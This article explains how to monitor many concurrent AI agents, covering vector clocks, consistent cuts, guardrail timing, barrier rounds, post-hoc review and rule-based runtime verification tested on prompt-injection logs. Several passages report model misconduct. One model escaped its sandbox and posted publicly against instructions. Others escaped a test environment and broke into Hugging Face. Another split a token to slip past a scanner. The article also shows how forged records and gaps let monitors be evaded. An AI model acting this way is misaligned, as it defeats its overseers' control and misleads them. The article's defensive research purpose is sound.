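# Monitoring concurrent AI agents when no monitor sees a consistent state

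## Concurrent agents, their events and their monitors

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. At each step it might run a command, read a file or query a database, then use the result to choose the next step. Monitoring an agent means checking the record of those steps against rules, either while the agent works or afterwards. One agent's record is a single list in a known order, but when many agents run at once there are many lists, and often nothing establishes the order of entries on different lists.

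Developers now run agents in large numbers. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reported on 29 September that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had prompted around 950 agents to search a massive DNA database. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the search found an enzyme system whose function is still unknown, and the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. Software does most of the checking at that scale because a person cannot follow 950 agents at once.

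Some agents also build on each other's work. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. They worked in parallel on one shared repository (InfoQ, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost*, 2026). According to teaching slides from UT Austin, an agent claims a task through a small file named after the task, merges the other agents' work, deletes the file and publishes the result. If its claim collides with another agent's, it has to try again. Agents can also write to each other directly, as in the experimental teams described in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*.

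A monitor for such a team is a program that receives and checks records of what the agents do. The records arrive with different delays while the agents keep acting, so the system may never have been in the state that the monitor reconstructs. What the monitor can still determine depends on what the records show about the order of events.

### Events and the order between them

The theory comes from distributed computing, the study of programs that run in separate places and exchange messages. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) describes such a system as a collection of processes, each a sequence of events. Agents fit this description well enough. An *event* is one recorded step of one agent, such as a tool call, a write, or sending or receiving a message.

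How finely to divide the steps is a choice. The tool call is a natural unit because *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats tool calls as the only channel through which an agent observes or changes anything it shares with others. A repository of shared files can also count as a process that receives writes and returns data when read, just as Lamport counted the memory units of a single computer as separate processes.

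In this example, agent A reviews changes to a website and agent B deploys them. A approves a change, sends the approval to B, and then revokes it, perhaps because it has found a bug. B starts, receives the approval, and deploys the change to the live site. A does not tell B about the revocation.

Lamport's *happened-before* relation orders these events without a clock. Within one agent, each event happened before the later ones. Across agents, the sending of a message happened before its receipt. If x happened before y, and y before z, then x happened before z. So A's approval happened before B's deployment, because A sent the message after approving and B received it before deploying.

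No such chain connects the revocation and the deployment in either direction, so in Lamport's terms they are *concurrent*. Concurrent events need not be simultaneous. A might have revoked an hour before B deployed, and the two events would still be concurrent because no message carried the news. If the records contain only the six events above, they don't establish which of the two came first.

The *causal past* of an event is the set of all events that happened before it. These are the only events that could have influenced it. The causal past of the deployment contains B's start, A's approval, A's sending of the approval and B's receipt, but not the revocation. Whether B acted reasonably should be judged only by the events in this set.

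Lamport had two objections to stamping every event with the time of day. A specification has to refer to things that are observable inside the system, so a rule about physical time requires the system to contain real clocks, and real clocks are never perfectly accurate. Timestamps can still help when the clocks' error has a known bound, but happened-before does not need this assumption.

### Vector clocks and consistent cuts

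A monitor needs a way to determine the order of events from the records. Lamport gave each process a counter that increases between events. Every message carries the sender's current value, and the receiver moves its own counter past that value. In the example, A's events are numbered 1, 2 and 3. B starts at 1, moves to 3 when it receives the approval (which carried a 2), and deploys at 4.

These numbers never contradict happened-before, but they also order events that happened-before leaves unordered. In a log sorted by these numbers, the revocation, at 3, comes before the deployment, at 4, so the deployment appears to lack a valid approval. If A's counter had jumped to 10 before the revocation, as Lamport's rules permit, the deployment would come first. Lamport states that the total order depends on the choice of clocks and that the system of events determines only the partial order, happened-before.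 An alarm based on the sorted log would therefore be an artefact of the counters.

A *vector clock* avoids this by having each agent keep a list of counters, one for every agent. An agent adds 1 to its own entry at every event and includes its list in each message it sends. The receiver takes the larger value in each position and then adds 1 to its own entry. When the approval arrives with (2,0), B's list is (0,1). The larger values are (2,1), and adding 1 to B's own entry gives (2,2).

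| Agent A | Clock | Agent B | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves | (1,0) | starts | (0,1) |
| sends the approval | (2,0) | receives the approval | (2,2) |
| revokes | (3,0) | deploys | (2,3) |

(Events in the same row have no particular relation in time.)

An event's clock gives the number of events from each agent in its causal past, counting the event itself for its own agent. The deployment's clock, (2,3), therefore includes two events of A and three of B, one of which is the deployment. One event happened before another if its clock is no larger in any position and the two clocks differ. The approval's clock, (1,0), is smaller than the deployment's in both positions, so the approval happened first. The revocation's clock, (3,0), is larger than the deployment's in the first position and smaller in the second, so the revocation and the deployment are concurrent.

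The same numbers can be used to check whether a combined state is consistent. A *cut* picks one point in each agent's history, and it is a *consistent cut* if every message received before the cut was also sent before it. The cut "A has approved, B has received" contains only one event of A, but the clock of B's receipt is (2,2), so B's history already depends on two. The cut is inconsistent because B would hold an approval that A had not yet sent.

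In general, let $V_j$ be the clock of the last event of agent $j$ inside the cut, and let $c_i$ be the number of events of agent $i$ inside it. The cut is consistent exactly when

$$c_i \ge V_j[i] \quad \text{for all agents } i \text{ and } j.$$

An agent with no event inside the cut counts as having a clock of zeros. Each of the two agents has four possible points (after zero, one, two or three events), which makes 16 cuts. Four of them fail the test because B has received the approval, or gone on to deploy, when A has not yet sent it. The other 12 are states the system could have passed through.

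Passing the test shows only that the run could have gone through a cut. The cuts "A has revoked, B has not yet deployed" and "B has deployed, A has not yet revoked" both pass, but the actual run went through exactly one of them. Ten orders of the six events agree with the records. The revocation comes before the deployment in seven of them and after it in three. These counts are not odds, because they depend on how many other events there are and not on how fast either agent works.

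Getting the agents to record a snapshot, a state that matches a consistent cut, while they keep running takes a protocol of its own.

### Late, partial and inconsistent views

People complain that a monitor "doesn't have the full picture" when they mean one of several different things, and the remedies differ.

A *delayed* view was correct earlier but is now out of date. For example, the monitor may hold "A has sent the approval, B has received it", a possible and complete state, when A has since revoked the approval and B has deployed. *Runtime Verification for Decentralized and Distributed Systems*, by Francalanza, Pérez and Sánchez, cites a 1987 list of difficulties by Joyce and colleagues that includes delay between nodes, because it makes the state of a system at any given time hard to determine. A delayed view does no harm to an audit a week later, but the delay matters a great deal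 if someone wants to stop the deployment.

A *partial* view is missing information that the monitor won't get by waiting longer. Messages can be lost, or the monitor may cover only some of the agents. Lyu and colleagues measured a case where this would matter. On a live cluster of servers, one agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. A second agent had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of a service that later takes a small share of live traffic, using whatever version the service was running. The first agent listed the services before the canary existed. The second agent read the version 4.5 seconds into the run and created the canary from it at 6.1 seconds, and the first agent made the repair at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the cluster ended up with a canary on the faulty version. A monitor assigned to only one of the agents would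 have found that agent's work competent.

An *inconsistent* view combines parts that could not all belong to the same moment, like the cut in which B holds an unsent approval. Unequal delays alone can produce one. Lamport showed this with a central scheduler that handles requests in the order they arrive. One process sends the scheduler a request and then sends a message to a second process. After receiving that message, the second process sends its own request, which reaches the scheduler first. If the scheduler were a central log and the requests were log entries, the log would show the effect before its cause, even though every entry was correct and none was missing.

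Vector clocks help most with inconsistency. Suppose the monitor has A's approval, (1,0), and then gets B's receipt, (2,2). The 2 in the first position shows that A has had a second event whose record has not arrived. The monitor can hold B's record until A's arrives, so that its view is delayed rather than inconsistent. If A's record is lost, the monitor either waits forever or proceeds with a known gap.

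A monitor can detect a missing record from the clocks only if some record that did arrive depends on it. Suppose every record arrives except A's revocation. The other five are consistent with one another, so the monitor cannot distinguish "A has not revoked" from "A has revoked and the record is still on its way". Only a further event of A, with a clock of (4,0), would reveal that a record is missing. Revocations and cancellations are often the last thing an agent does on a matter, so the missing records that a monitor cannot detect are unusually likely to be important.

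### Monitors that report and gates that block

So far the monitor only receives records and gives a *verdict*, such as satisfied, violated or unknown. It can do this online, while the agents run, or offline, from a finished log. Someone may then act on the verdict. For example, *Challenges in Fault-tolerant Distributed Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, mentions recovery code that reboots the system or releases its resources after a violation. But a reboot does little to reverse a violation that has already happened, such as deleting a database or sending an email.

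A *gate* holds back an action until a check finishes. Francalanza and colleagues describe an example from ordinary software, in which Luo and Roşu's monitors block an individual thread (one of a program's parallel strands) when its next step might break a rule.

A monitor that can block actions may still base its decisions on an inconsistent view of the agents. If a gate in front of B's deployment checks only B's records, it finds a received approval and lets the deployment through, even if A has since revoked the approval. If the gate queries A first, A can truthfully reply that the approval stands, then revoke it before the reply arrives. Routing revocations through the same gate, and having them take effect there, solves this problem because the gate handles the revocation and the deployment request one at a time, which establishes their order. A deployment request that reaches the gate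 after the revocation is blocked.

Lyu and colleagues tested two-phase locking, a standard database method in which an agent reserves what it reads or writes and others wait until it has finished. On their ten contended workloads, this was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and the agents deadlocked (each waiting for something that another held) 0.81 times per trial. Agents hold their locks while they think, which takes minutes, whereas a database transaction takes milliseconds.

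Agents can also agree on an order without a central gate. In Lamport's algorithm, a process acts on its request only when that request is the earliest it knows of and every other process has sent it a message with a later timestamp. But if one process stops, all the others halt too.

### Rules about what must never happen and what must happen eventually

Lamport's algorithm shares one resource among several processes, and its requirements illustrate the two basic kinds of rule. One requirement is that a process must release the resource before another process gets it. This is a *safety property*, a rule that something bad never happens. If two processes ever hold the resource at once, a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to show the violation, and nothing that follows can undo it.

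Another requirement is that every request is eventually granted, provided that every process that gets the resource eventually releases it. This is a *liveness property*, meaning that something good must eventually happen. No finite log can violate it, because an agent that has waited a week for its turn may still get it tomorrow. Adding a deadline ("within an hour") turns the rule into a safety property, but checking it then requires a clock.

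Monitors are therefore mainly useful for safety properties. Every violation of a safety property is finite, but a monitor may still miss it, and some rules leave a monitor with no prospect of reaching a conclusive verdict (the question of monitorability). The wording of a rule also matters when agents are concurrent. For example, "no deployment after a revocation" has at least two readings.

On the causal reading, no deployment may have the revocation of its approval in its causal past. Vector clocks are enough to check this. The deployment's clock includes only two events of A, and the revocation is A's third, so the verdict is "satisfied". On the real-time reading, no deployment may come later than the revocation by an ideal outside clock. Here the verdict is "unknown", and collecting the same six records more carefully will not change that. The causal reading suits a judgement on whether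 B misbehaved. The website's owner, who has a buggy change live, probably cares about the real-time reading. Lamport's remaining requirement, that requests be granted in the order in which processes make them, is causal. He pointed out that it does not settle which of two concurrent requests should go first.

### What the records have to be like

All of this reasoning assumes that the records, including their clocks, are truthful. If B stamps its receipt (0,2) instead of (2,2), the impossible cut from earlier passes the test, since 1 is not less than 0. The software that executes the tool calls should therefore maintain the counters, and the model should not be able to alter them. A model's own summary of its work is weaker evidence than these records.

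Many guarantees also assume that agents may stop but do not send false messages. Researchers distinguish *crash* failures, in which a process halts, from *Byzantine* failures, in which it may do anything, including sending contradictory messages to two monitors. Assuming no false messages is a strong assumption for language models, because a model can report that the tests passed when it never ran them. The assumption is easier to accept if the monitor ignores the model's report and relies on the platform's records of the tests.

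Even stopping is hard to detect, because a crashed agent and a thinking agent both leave no record. Lamport remarked that the whole concept of failure makes sense only in physical time. Agents think for minutes, so a monitor that declares an agent dead after a minute's silence will often be wrong.

The last assumption is that all communication is recorded. Suppose A, after revoking, posts a note on a public web page that the change has a bug, and B reads it and deploys anyway. If neither the post nor the visit is logged, the monitor has only the six records from the table. It finds that the revocation and the deployment were concurrent and that the causal rule was satisfied. Had the platform recorded the post as a sending and the visit as a receipt, the post would carry the clock (4,0), B's reading (4,3) and the deployment (4,4). No entry in the revocation's clock, (3,0), is larger than the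 matching entry in (4,4), so the revocation was in the deployment's causal past and B broke the rule.

A telephone plays the same role in Lamport's example. A person enters a request at one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who enters a request at a second computer, and the system may put the friend's request first. With AI agents, the missing link between events can be harder to spot, because both tool calls may well be in the log. But a log that lists addresses without contents or versions does not show that the text B fetched was the text A had posted.

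Hidden channels add chains of influence that the records lack, but never remove any. If truthful records show that one event happened before another, that conclusion holds whatever else the agents communicated. Likewise, a cut that fails the consistency test remains impossible. But events that the records show as concurrent may actually be ordered, and any cut that passed the test may be impossible. With the web page as a hidden channel, "B has deployed, A has not yet revoked" still passes the monitor's test, although the system was never in that state.

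## Agent platforms in use: what their monitors see and when

Most agent platforms include some kind of monitor, and what it can prevent depends largely on when it runs. It may run while the agent works, during a pause between rounds of work, or after the agent has acted. The makers describe the drawbacks of these choices fairly openly in their documentation.

### Checks that run alongside the agent

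The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library for building agents. It includes automatic checks called *guardrails*. An input guardrail receives the same input as the agent and typically uses a small, cheap model to check it. If the guardrail finds a problem, the library raises an error and halts the run.

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the guardrail and the agent start at the same time by default. This spares the user a wait, but OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) or run tools by the time the guardrail check fails. Stopping the agent then prevents further actions but doesn't undo the ones already taken.

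A developer can switch to a blocking mode, where the guardrail must finish before the model starts. A rejected request then uses no tokens on the main model and runs none of its tools, but harmless requests also have to wait for the check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than "avoiding speculative work". That work may include cancelling a customer's order.

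Blocking mode does not widen what a guardrail covers. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output, so in a chain of four agents the middle two have neither. Tool guardrails fill part of this gap by running before and after every call to a function the developer has written. They don't apply to OpenAI's hosted tools or to the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and patching files, which arguably most need checking.

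OpenAI recommends approvals for sensitive actions such as shell commands and edits. The run records a request instead of executing the tool, and waits until a person or a policy accepts or rejects it. The request can be out of date by then, because the developer may store the paused run and resume it when the decision arrives. If agent B asks on Friday to deploy a change and a person approves on Monday, agent A could have revoked its own approval over the weekend. OpenAI's general advice to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect would help here, if the validation checks the current state.

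Parallel checks can also interfere with each other. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends running checks ("rails") in parallel when they are independent. It warns that checks which alter the input can produce wrong results through race conditions, where the outcome depends on which operation happens first. For example, if one check strips passwords from a message while another searches the message for passwords, the search may miss them.

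### How many actions get through

Suppose an agent and an input check both start at time zero. The agent completes an action every 2 seconds, and the check fails after 5 seconds.

| Time | The agent's action | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Has edited a file in its own copy of the repository | Yes, by restoring the earlier version |
| 4 s | Has emailed a customer | No, a second email can only correct the first |
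| 5 s (stop) | Is halfway through deleting a test server | Only if the request has not gone out, or if a backup exists |

The agent has completed two actions and started a third. In general, if an action takes $p$ seconds and the stop comes $d$ seconds after the check began, the agent completes

$$\lfloor d/p \rfloor$$

actions and may have one more under way. The delay $d$ has to include the time that records take to reach the monitor and the time that the stop takes to reach the agent. If the check needs a record and the platform delivers records once a minute, a 5-second check can mean a delay of 65 seconds, or 32 actions. If one of the agent's own actions triggers the check, that action adds one to the count.

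An action in progress is also a problem for the monitor, because halting the agent does not cancel a request it has already sent. The server may disappear after the agent stops, leaving a call without a result in the agent's record.

Stricter checks let fewer actions through but slow down harmless work. The next table assumes a harmless job of ten actions, two of them irreversible, and the same 5-second check.

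| Arrangement | What can happen before a check fails | Time for the harmless job |
|---|---|---|
| One check, in parallel | Two actions, of any kind | 20 s |
| One check, before the start | Nothing | 25 s |
| A check before every action | Nothing that has not passed its own check | 70 s |
| A check before irreversible actions only | Reversible actions | 30 s |

The last arrangement seems the best compromise, but someone has to know in advance which actions are irreversible. Whether an action can be undone may depend on what other agents do. Restoring the edited file at 5 seconds is enough if no other agent has read it, but if agent B read it at 3 seconds, B is now working from text that is no longer in the file. Vector clocks help with the clean-up by showing which agents the edit could have affected. If the edit was A's seventh event, every agent whose clock shows 7 or more in A's position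 has the edit in its causal past and may need checking.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Its task came from a public contest in training a small language model quickly, and the contest rules called for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), then opened a pull request, or proposed change, on the public repository. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but this did not undo its effects, because other participants had already seen it and used the method. Six later record entries cite it, including one by a rival company's AI model.

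The count also grows with the number of agents. Sixteen agents that each take 2 seconds per action complete 32 actions in 5 seconds. Stopping the one that failed its check leaves the other 15 running.

### Rounds with a barrier

A platform can avoid much of the confusion about order by making agents wait for each other. LangGraph, a library from LangChain, organises work as a graph. The graph's nodes are pieces of code, each of which may contain a whole agent, and they run in rounds that LangChain calls super-steps. The nodes in a round read the shared state as it stood when the round began. Their updates become visible to other nodes only in the next round, which starts after every node in the current round has finished. This waiting point is called a *barrier*. LangGraph can save a snapshot of the graph's state, called a checkpoint, at each super-step, using the component described in LangChain's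 *Checkpointers*.

The state at the end of a round is consistent because every message received before that point was also sent before it. By the end of round 5, for example, nodes have read only updates that other nodes wrote to the shared state in round 4 or earlier. The round numbers are enough to establish this, so the monitor doesn't need vector clocks. Updates from round 5 that no node has read yet are the messages in transit, and the saved state includes them too.

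The barrier also gives the real-time order of any two events in different rounds, which vector clocks cannot do, because each round ends before the next begins. Suppose A revokes its approval in round 2. If B deploys in round 3, the deployment came later, and B could have seen the revocation in the shared state. If B deploys in round 2, the snapshot contains both the revoked approval and the deployed change, and their order is unknown.

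A barrier can slow a job because every round lasts as long as its slowest node. Suppose one agent needs 10 seconds for its first piece of work and 60 for its second, and another needs 60 and then 10. Without a barrier, both finish after 70 seconds, but with one, each round takes 60 seconds and the job takes 120.

A check at the barrier can hold back the next round, but it comes too late for the round that has just ended. If a node contains an agent that makes a hundred tool calls, the check comes after the hundredth. Restate objects that a checkpoint doesn't record which line of code the system had reached. Restate sells a competing product, but its objection does follow from saving state only at boundaries.

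Several kinds of action bypass the barrier. LangGraph holds back updates to the graph's state until the round ends, but an email goes out mid-round. Two nodes may also communicate through a hidden channel, for example when one writes a file that the other reads in the same round. The cut at the end of the round is still consistent because both nodes have stopped, but the graph's state does not show that one influenced the other. If a node starts a background job and returns without waiting for it, the job keeps running across the barrier, so not everything has stopped when the round ends.

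Threads can also pass information through shared memory. LangChain distinguishes checkpoints, which hold the state of one thread (a single conversation or task), from stores, which hold data outside that state and across threads. Stores can cause stale reads and lost updates. They can also make snapshots of several threads inconsistent, because two threads have no barrier in common. Suppose thread 1 writes a fact to the store during round 8, and thread 2 reads the fact and saves a checkpoint. Each thread's checkpoints are consistent on their own, but a monitor that combines this one with thread 1's checkpoint from the end of round 7 gets an inconsistent state, in which thread 2 has read a fact that nobody has written yet.

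Recovery after a failure can produce the same mismatch with the outside world. LangChain explains that if a node fails, the developer can restart the graph from the last successful step. LangGraph also keeps the updates of nodes that finished in the failed round, so they need not run again, but the failed node starts over. If that node had emailed a customer before it failed, the restored state doesn't include the email, although the customer has received it. The restored state and the customer's inbox together form an inconsistent cut. Unless the developer has guarded against repeats, the customer then gets a second email.

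### Review after the fact

OpenAI also monitors the agents it uses internally, on a much longer time scale than a guardrail. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a series of monitoring layers that ends with a human response. Probes examine patterns in the model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer assesses conversations and tool use, and investigative agents analyse transcripts together with system records.

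According to webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system covers all internal traffic of Codex, the company's coding agent. It also covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by rewarding successful attempts) that involves models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most workloads of models that OpenAI rates above the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI extended its coverage.

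OpenAI reported that in September a model found a way onto the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also simulated a July incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It estimated that the upgraded monitoring system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

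At one action every 2 seconds, an agent can take 540 actions in 18 minutes and 900 in 30. Many agents are slower, and at one action a minute the numbers fall to 18 and 30. At either rate, a review this slow can't prevent an individual harmful action, but it can interrupt a harmful course of action that takes many steps. In the July incident, there was over a day to do that. In the pull request case, the model searched for an hour and then published within moments. A monitor with a 30-minute delay would have been in time if the search had triggered it early on, but not if only the upload had.

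How late a review comes depends on which event the delay is counted from, as well as on the delay's length. An earlier version of OpenAI's monitor, from March 2026, reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, according to Blockchain News. If an agent works for ten hours and does something harmful in the first minute, the review may therefore come almost ten and a half hours after the harmful act. The March version read the full conversation history, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its coverage, mainly in bespoke or local setups. Because these gaps are concentrated in particular setups, the monitor may lack an agent's entire record if one agent in a team runs in such a setup.

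Slow review can catch some violations that a quick gate can't, because they show only in a sequence of actions. In another incident that OpenAI described in July, a scanner blocked a model's attempt to use an authentication token, a kind of password for software. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program ran, so that the scanner never processed the whole token. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence is not. It then built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. Such a monitor still has to allow the early steps, because it can't recognise a pattern until enough of the steps have happened.

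OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, so this is weaker evidence than a test on identical runs.

### One log for many agents

Most of these checks follow one agent or session at a time, but tracing tools for multi-agent systems are meant to record the whole team. Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues presented one such tool, *LumiMAS*, at the AAMAS conference in May 2026. It logs when the application and each agent start and finish, and every model call and tool use in between. With each event it stores details such as token counts and the model's output. A small neural network, trained only on logs of normal runs, reconstructs each new log, and LumiMAS treats a large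 reconstruction error as a sign of trouble.

The log is a single chronological sequence, which is harmless when agents take turns. When they work in parallel, the sequence imposes an order on concurrent events, much as sorting by Lamport's counters does. The log also has no event types for sending or receiving messages, so to recover the happened-before relation, a monitor would have to infer from the text which agent had read what.

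Solomon and colleagues report that their detector takes an average of 0.057 seconds to decide, against 8.448 seconds for the fastest method that has a language model judge the run. An agent that takes one action every 2 seconds would complete four actions before the slower method decided and none before the detector did. But both times cover only the decision, on a log that already exists. Some of the detector's inputs, such as how long an agent's execution lasted, are available only after that agent has finished. If an agent goes wrong in the first minute of a ten-minute run, the detector may not flag it until about nine minutes later.

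The detector was fast but modestly accurate. On test sets in which half the logs contained a failure, it was right 75% of the time on average. It caught 76.8% of the failures and raised a false alarm on 26.7% of the normal runs. Accuracy varied widely. It was 94% when a malicious web page lured agents into following link after link, which changes the shape of the log, but 48%, no better than chance, when someone had planted false information in the agents' database. The slower language-model judge reached 80% in that case.

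In ordinary use, far fewer than half of all runs will fail. If 10 runs in 1,000 fail, a detector with these average rates catches about 8 of them and raises about 264 false alarms. Solomon and colleagues added a second stage, in which a language model classifies the suspicious logs, and cut the false-alarm rate by about 60%. That would leave roughly 106 false alarms, but every log that the fast detector flags would again have to wait for a language-model call.

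## Policy checks on a tool-call log, complete or with gaps

Solomon and colleagues' detector flags runs that look unusual. If people can write down exactly what an agent must not do, a program can instead check the log against those rules, with no training. Computer scientists call this *runtime verification*. It is easiest with one complete log in the right order, such as the tool calls of a single agent on a platform that records all of them.

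### Verdicts on an unfinished log

Even a complete log stops at the present, while the agent may carry on. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, describe a common way to handle this, which Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed. The verdict depends on all the ways in which the log could continue. It is *satisfied* if the rule holds on every continuation, *violated* if the rule fails on every continuation, and *unknown* otherwise. Satisfied and violated are therefore final. (Some monitors use four or more verdicts, which helps when several monitors have to agree.)

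Some rules never get beyond "unknown". Pnueli and Zaks defined a rule as *monitorable* if a conclusive verdict always remains possible:

$$\text{for every finite log } u \text{ there is a continuation } v \text{ such that the verdict on } uv \text{ is satisfied or violated.}$$

If a rule fails this test, there is some log after which the operator could switch off the monitor and lose nothing. (In AI safety, "monitorability" also names a different question, whether a model's written reasoning reveals its conduct.)

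### Three rules for an agent

Suppose an agent handles customer data and sometimes has to ask a person for approval. The table gives the verdict on three rules after each new record.

| Time | New record | "Never send the customer file outside" | "Every approval request is eventually answered" | "Every approval request is answered within ten minutes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Agent asks for approval | unknown | unknown | unknown |
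| 9:08 | Agent reads a file | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 9:12 | Agent lists a folder | unknown | unknown | violated |
| 9:14 | A person answers | unknown | unknown | violated |
| 9:20 | Agent emails the customer file to an outside address | violated | unknown | violated |

The rule about the customer file is monitorable because, after any log, the agent could still send the file, which would make the verdict "violated". But the verdict can never be "satisfied" while the agent is running. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb point out in *If At First You Don't Succeed* that monitors can check "always" rules only for violations. An agent that follows the rule gets "unknown" for as long as it runs, which its operator can reasonably take as a good sign.

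"Every approval request is eventually answered" is a liveness property, so no log can violate it. No log can satisfy it either, because "every" covers an unlimited number of future requests, and any of them might never be answered. Achilleos and colleagues give "always, eventually" rules like this one as an example of what monitors cannot check at all. The narrower rule "the 9:00 request is eventually answered" is monitorable. If the answer arrives at 9:14, the verdict is then "satisfied".

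A ten-minute deadline makes the rule checkable, but the monitor needs a reliable clock. In the table, the deadline passes at 9:10, but the monitor detects the violation only at 9:12, because it can't tell from the log that time has passed until a new record arrives. If the agent sat idle, the monitor would need its own clock or a regular time signal. An agent that could write its own timestamps could make a late answer look on time. If the clocks that stamp the request and the answer may differ by 30 seconds, an answer stamped 10 minutes and 20 seconds after the request might have been on time, so the verdict should be "unknown".

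The deadline also changes the rule, since an answer after 11 minutes satisfies the original version but breaks the new one. If the task has a definite end, the platform can log that end instead of setting a deadline, and "eventually" can then mean "before the task ends". That final record also settles whether the rule about the customer file was followed.

Pnueli and Zaks's definition of monitorability is easy to meet. The combined rule "never send the customer file outside, and answer every request eventually" is monitorable because, whatever the log contains so far, sending the file would violate the rule. But the monitor still can't report anything useful about the requests. It is better to check the two halves separately, so that nobody mistakes a check on one for a check on both.

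### Recorded attacks and five formal rules

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested rules of this kind on logs that other researchers had collected, without running any agents themselves. One collection, AgentDojo, contains runs in which text has been planted, for example in an email, to hijack an agent. Another, STAC, contains 483 attacks in which calls that look harmless individually lead to a harmful last step. Kekatos and colleagues converted the logs into events and gave them to MonPoly, an existing monitor for rules about order, time and data.

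They wrote five rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices.

| Logs | Logs that broke a rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attacks (at the harmful last step) | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

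Two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC attacks. This is good evidence that the software applied the rules correctly, but it doesn't show whether the rules were good.

The 29.3% is a serious problem. It arose because none of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so the rule "no risky action without approval" flagged every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same results. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where moving money is often the agent's job, the five rules together caught 97.4% of successful attacks but flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions.

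The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals because the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again. The logs were complete in this respect and the verdicts were correct, but the rules did not fit the situation. Approvals are common where the set-up allows them. In τ-bench, a collection of customer-service conversations, the agent has to get the user's confirmation before it changes anything, and 1,039 of 1,980 conversations contain explicit permission before a change. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

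A rule did better when it used more of the agent's history. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule about moving money with one that flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, false alarms fell from 11 of 25 harmless runs to 6. Detection of successful attacks fell too, from 79.2% to 70.0%. (These figures are for a single rule, so they differ from those for all five.)

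Attackers could also evade the new rule with forged text. In each flagged banking run, Kekatos and colleagues added one line that presented the attacker's account as an ordinary past payee, and 94% of the flags disappeared because the monitor accepted any text in the right format. They then changed the rule to accept a payee only from the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. The same attack removed none of the flags under the changed rule, which did not reduce detection or increase false alarms. An attacker who can corrupt the lookup tool would still get past the monitor.

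Neither collection recorded timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could not test rules with time limits on them. They wrote their own logs to show what MonPoly could do. In one, a person consents to an export of data and the consent lasts 24 hours. An export 12 hours later passes, one after 48 hours is a violation, and another passes after the person consents again. This shows that the rule works as written, but not how often real agents would break it.

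The study used only old logs, so it can't show how an agent would react to being stopped. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, though, a rule flagged some action before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it flagged the harmful call itself. A gate running the same rules would have had a chance to act in both cases.

### A gate with a partial view

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a system that holds calls back while its monitors check them. Each monitor receives only part of the log, partly for privacy. For example, a monitor that checks whether someone approved a report may not need the report's text. Ferrando therefore asks when a partial view is enough for an exact answer.

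Let $\text{obs}(\tau)$ be what the monitor receives when the full log is $\tau$, and let $b(\tau)$ be the correct answer to the monitor's question. The view is sufficient exactly when

$$\text{obs}(\tau) = \text{obs}(\tau') \implies b(\tau) = b(\tau')$$

for all logs $\tau$ and $\tau'$ that could occur. If two logs look the same to the monitor but require different answers, it must get one of them wrong or decline to answer. A better algorithm can't help.

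Ferrando tested this with a rule that an agent may send out a report on an incident only after someone has approved a report on that incident. The approvals took place inside LangGraph, and the reports went out through a tool connected by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents access to tools. Seven scripted scenarios contained eight attempts to send a report, two of them legitimate. A separate monitor checked the destination and text of each report.

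| What the approval monitor received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Legitimate reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and MCP events, labelled by incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the labels | 1 | 0 |
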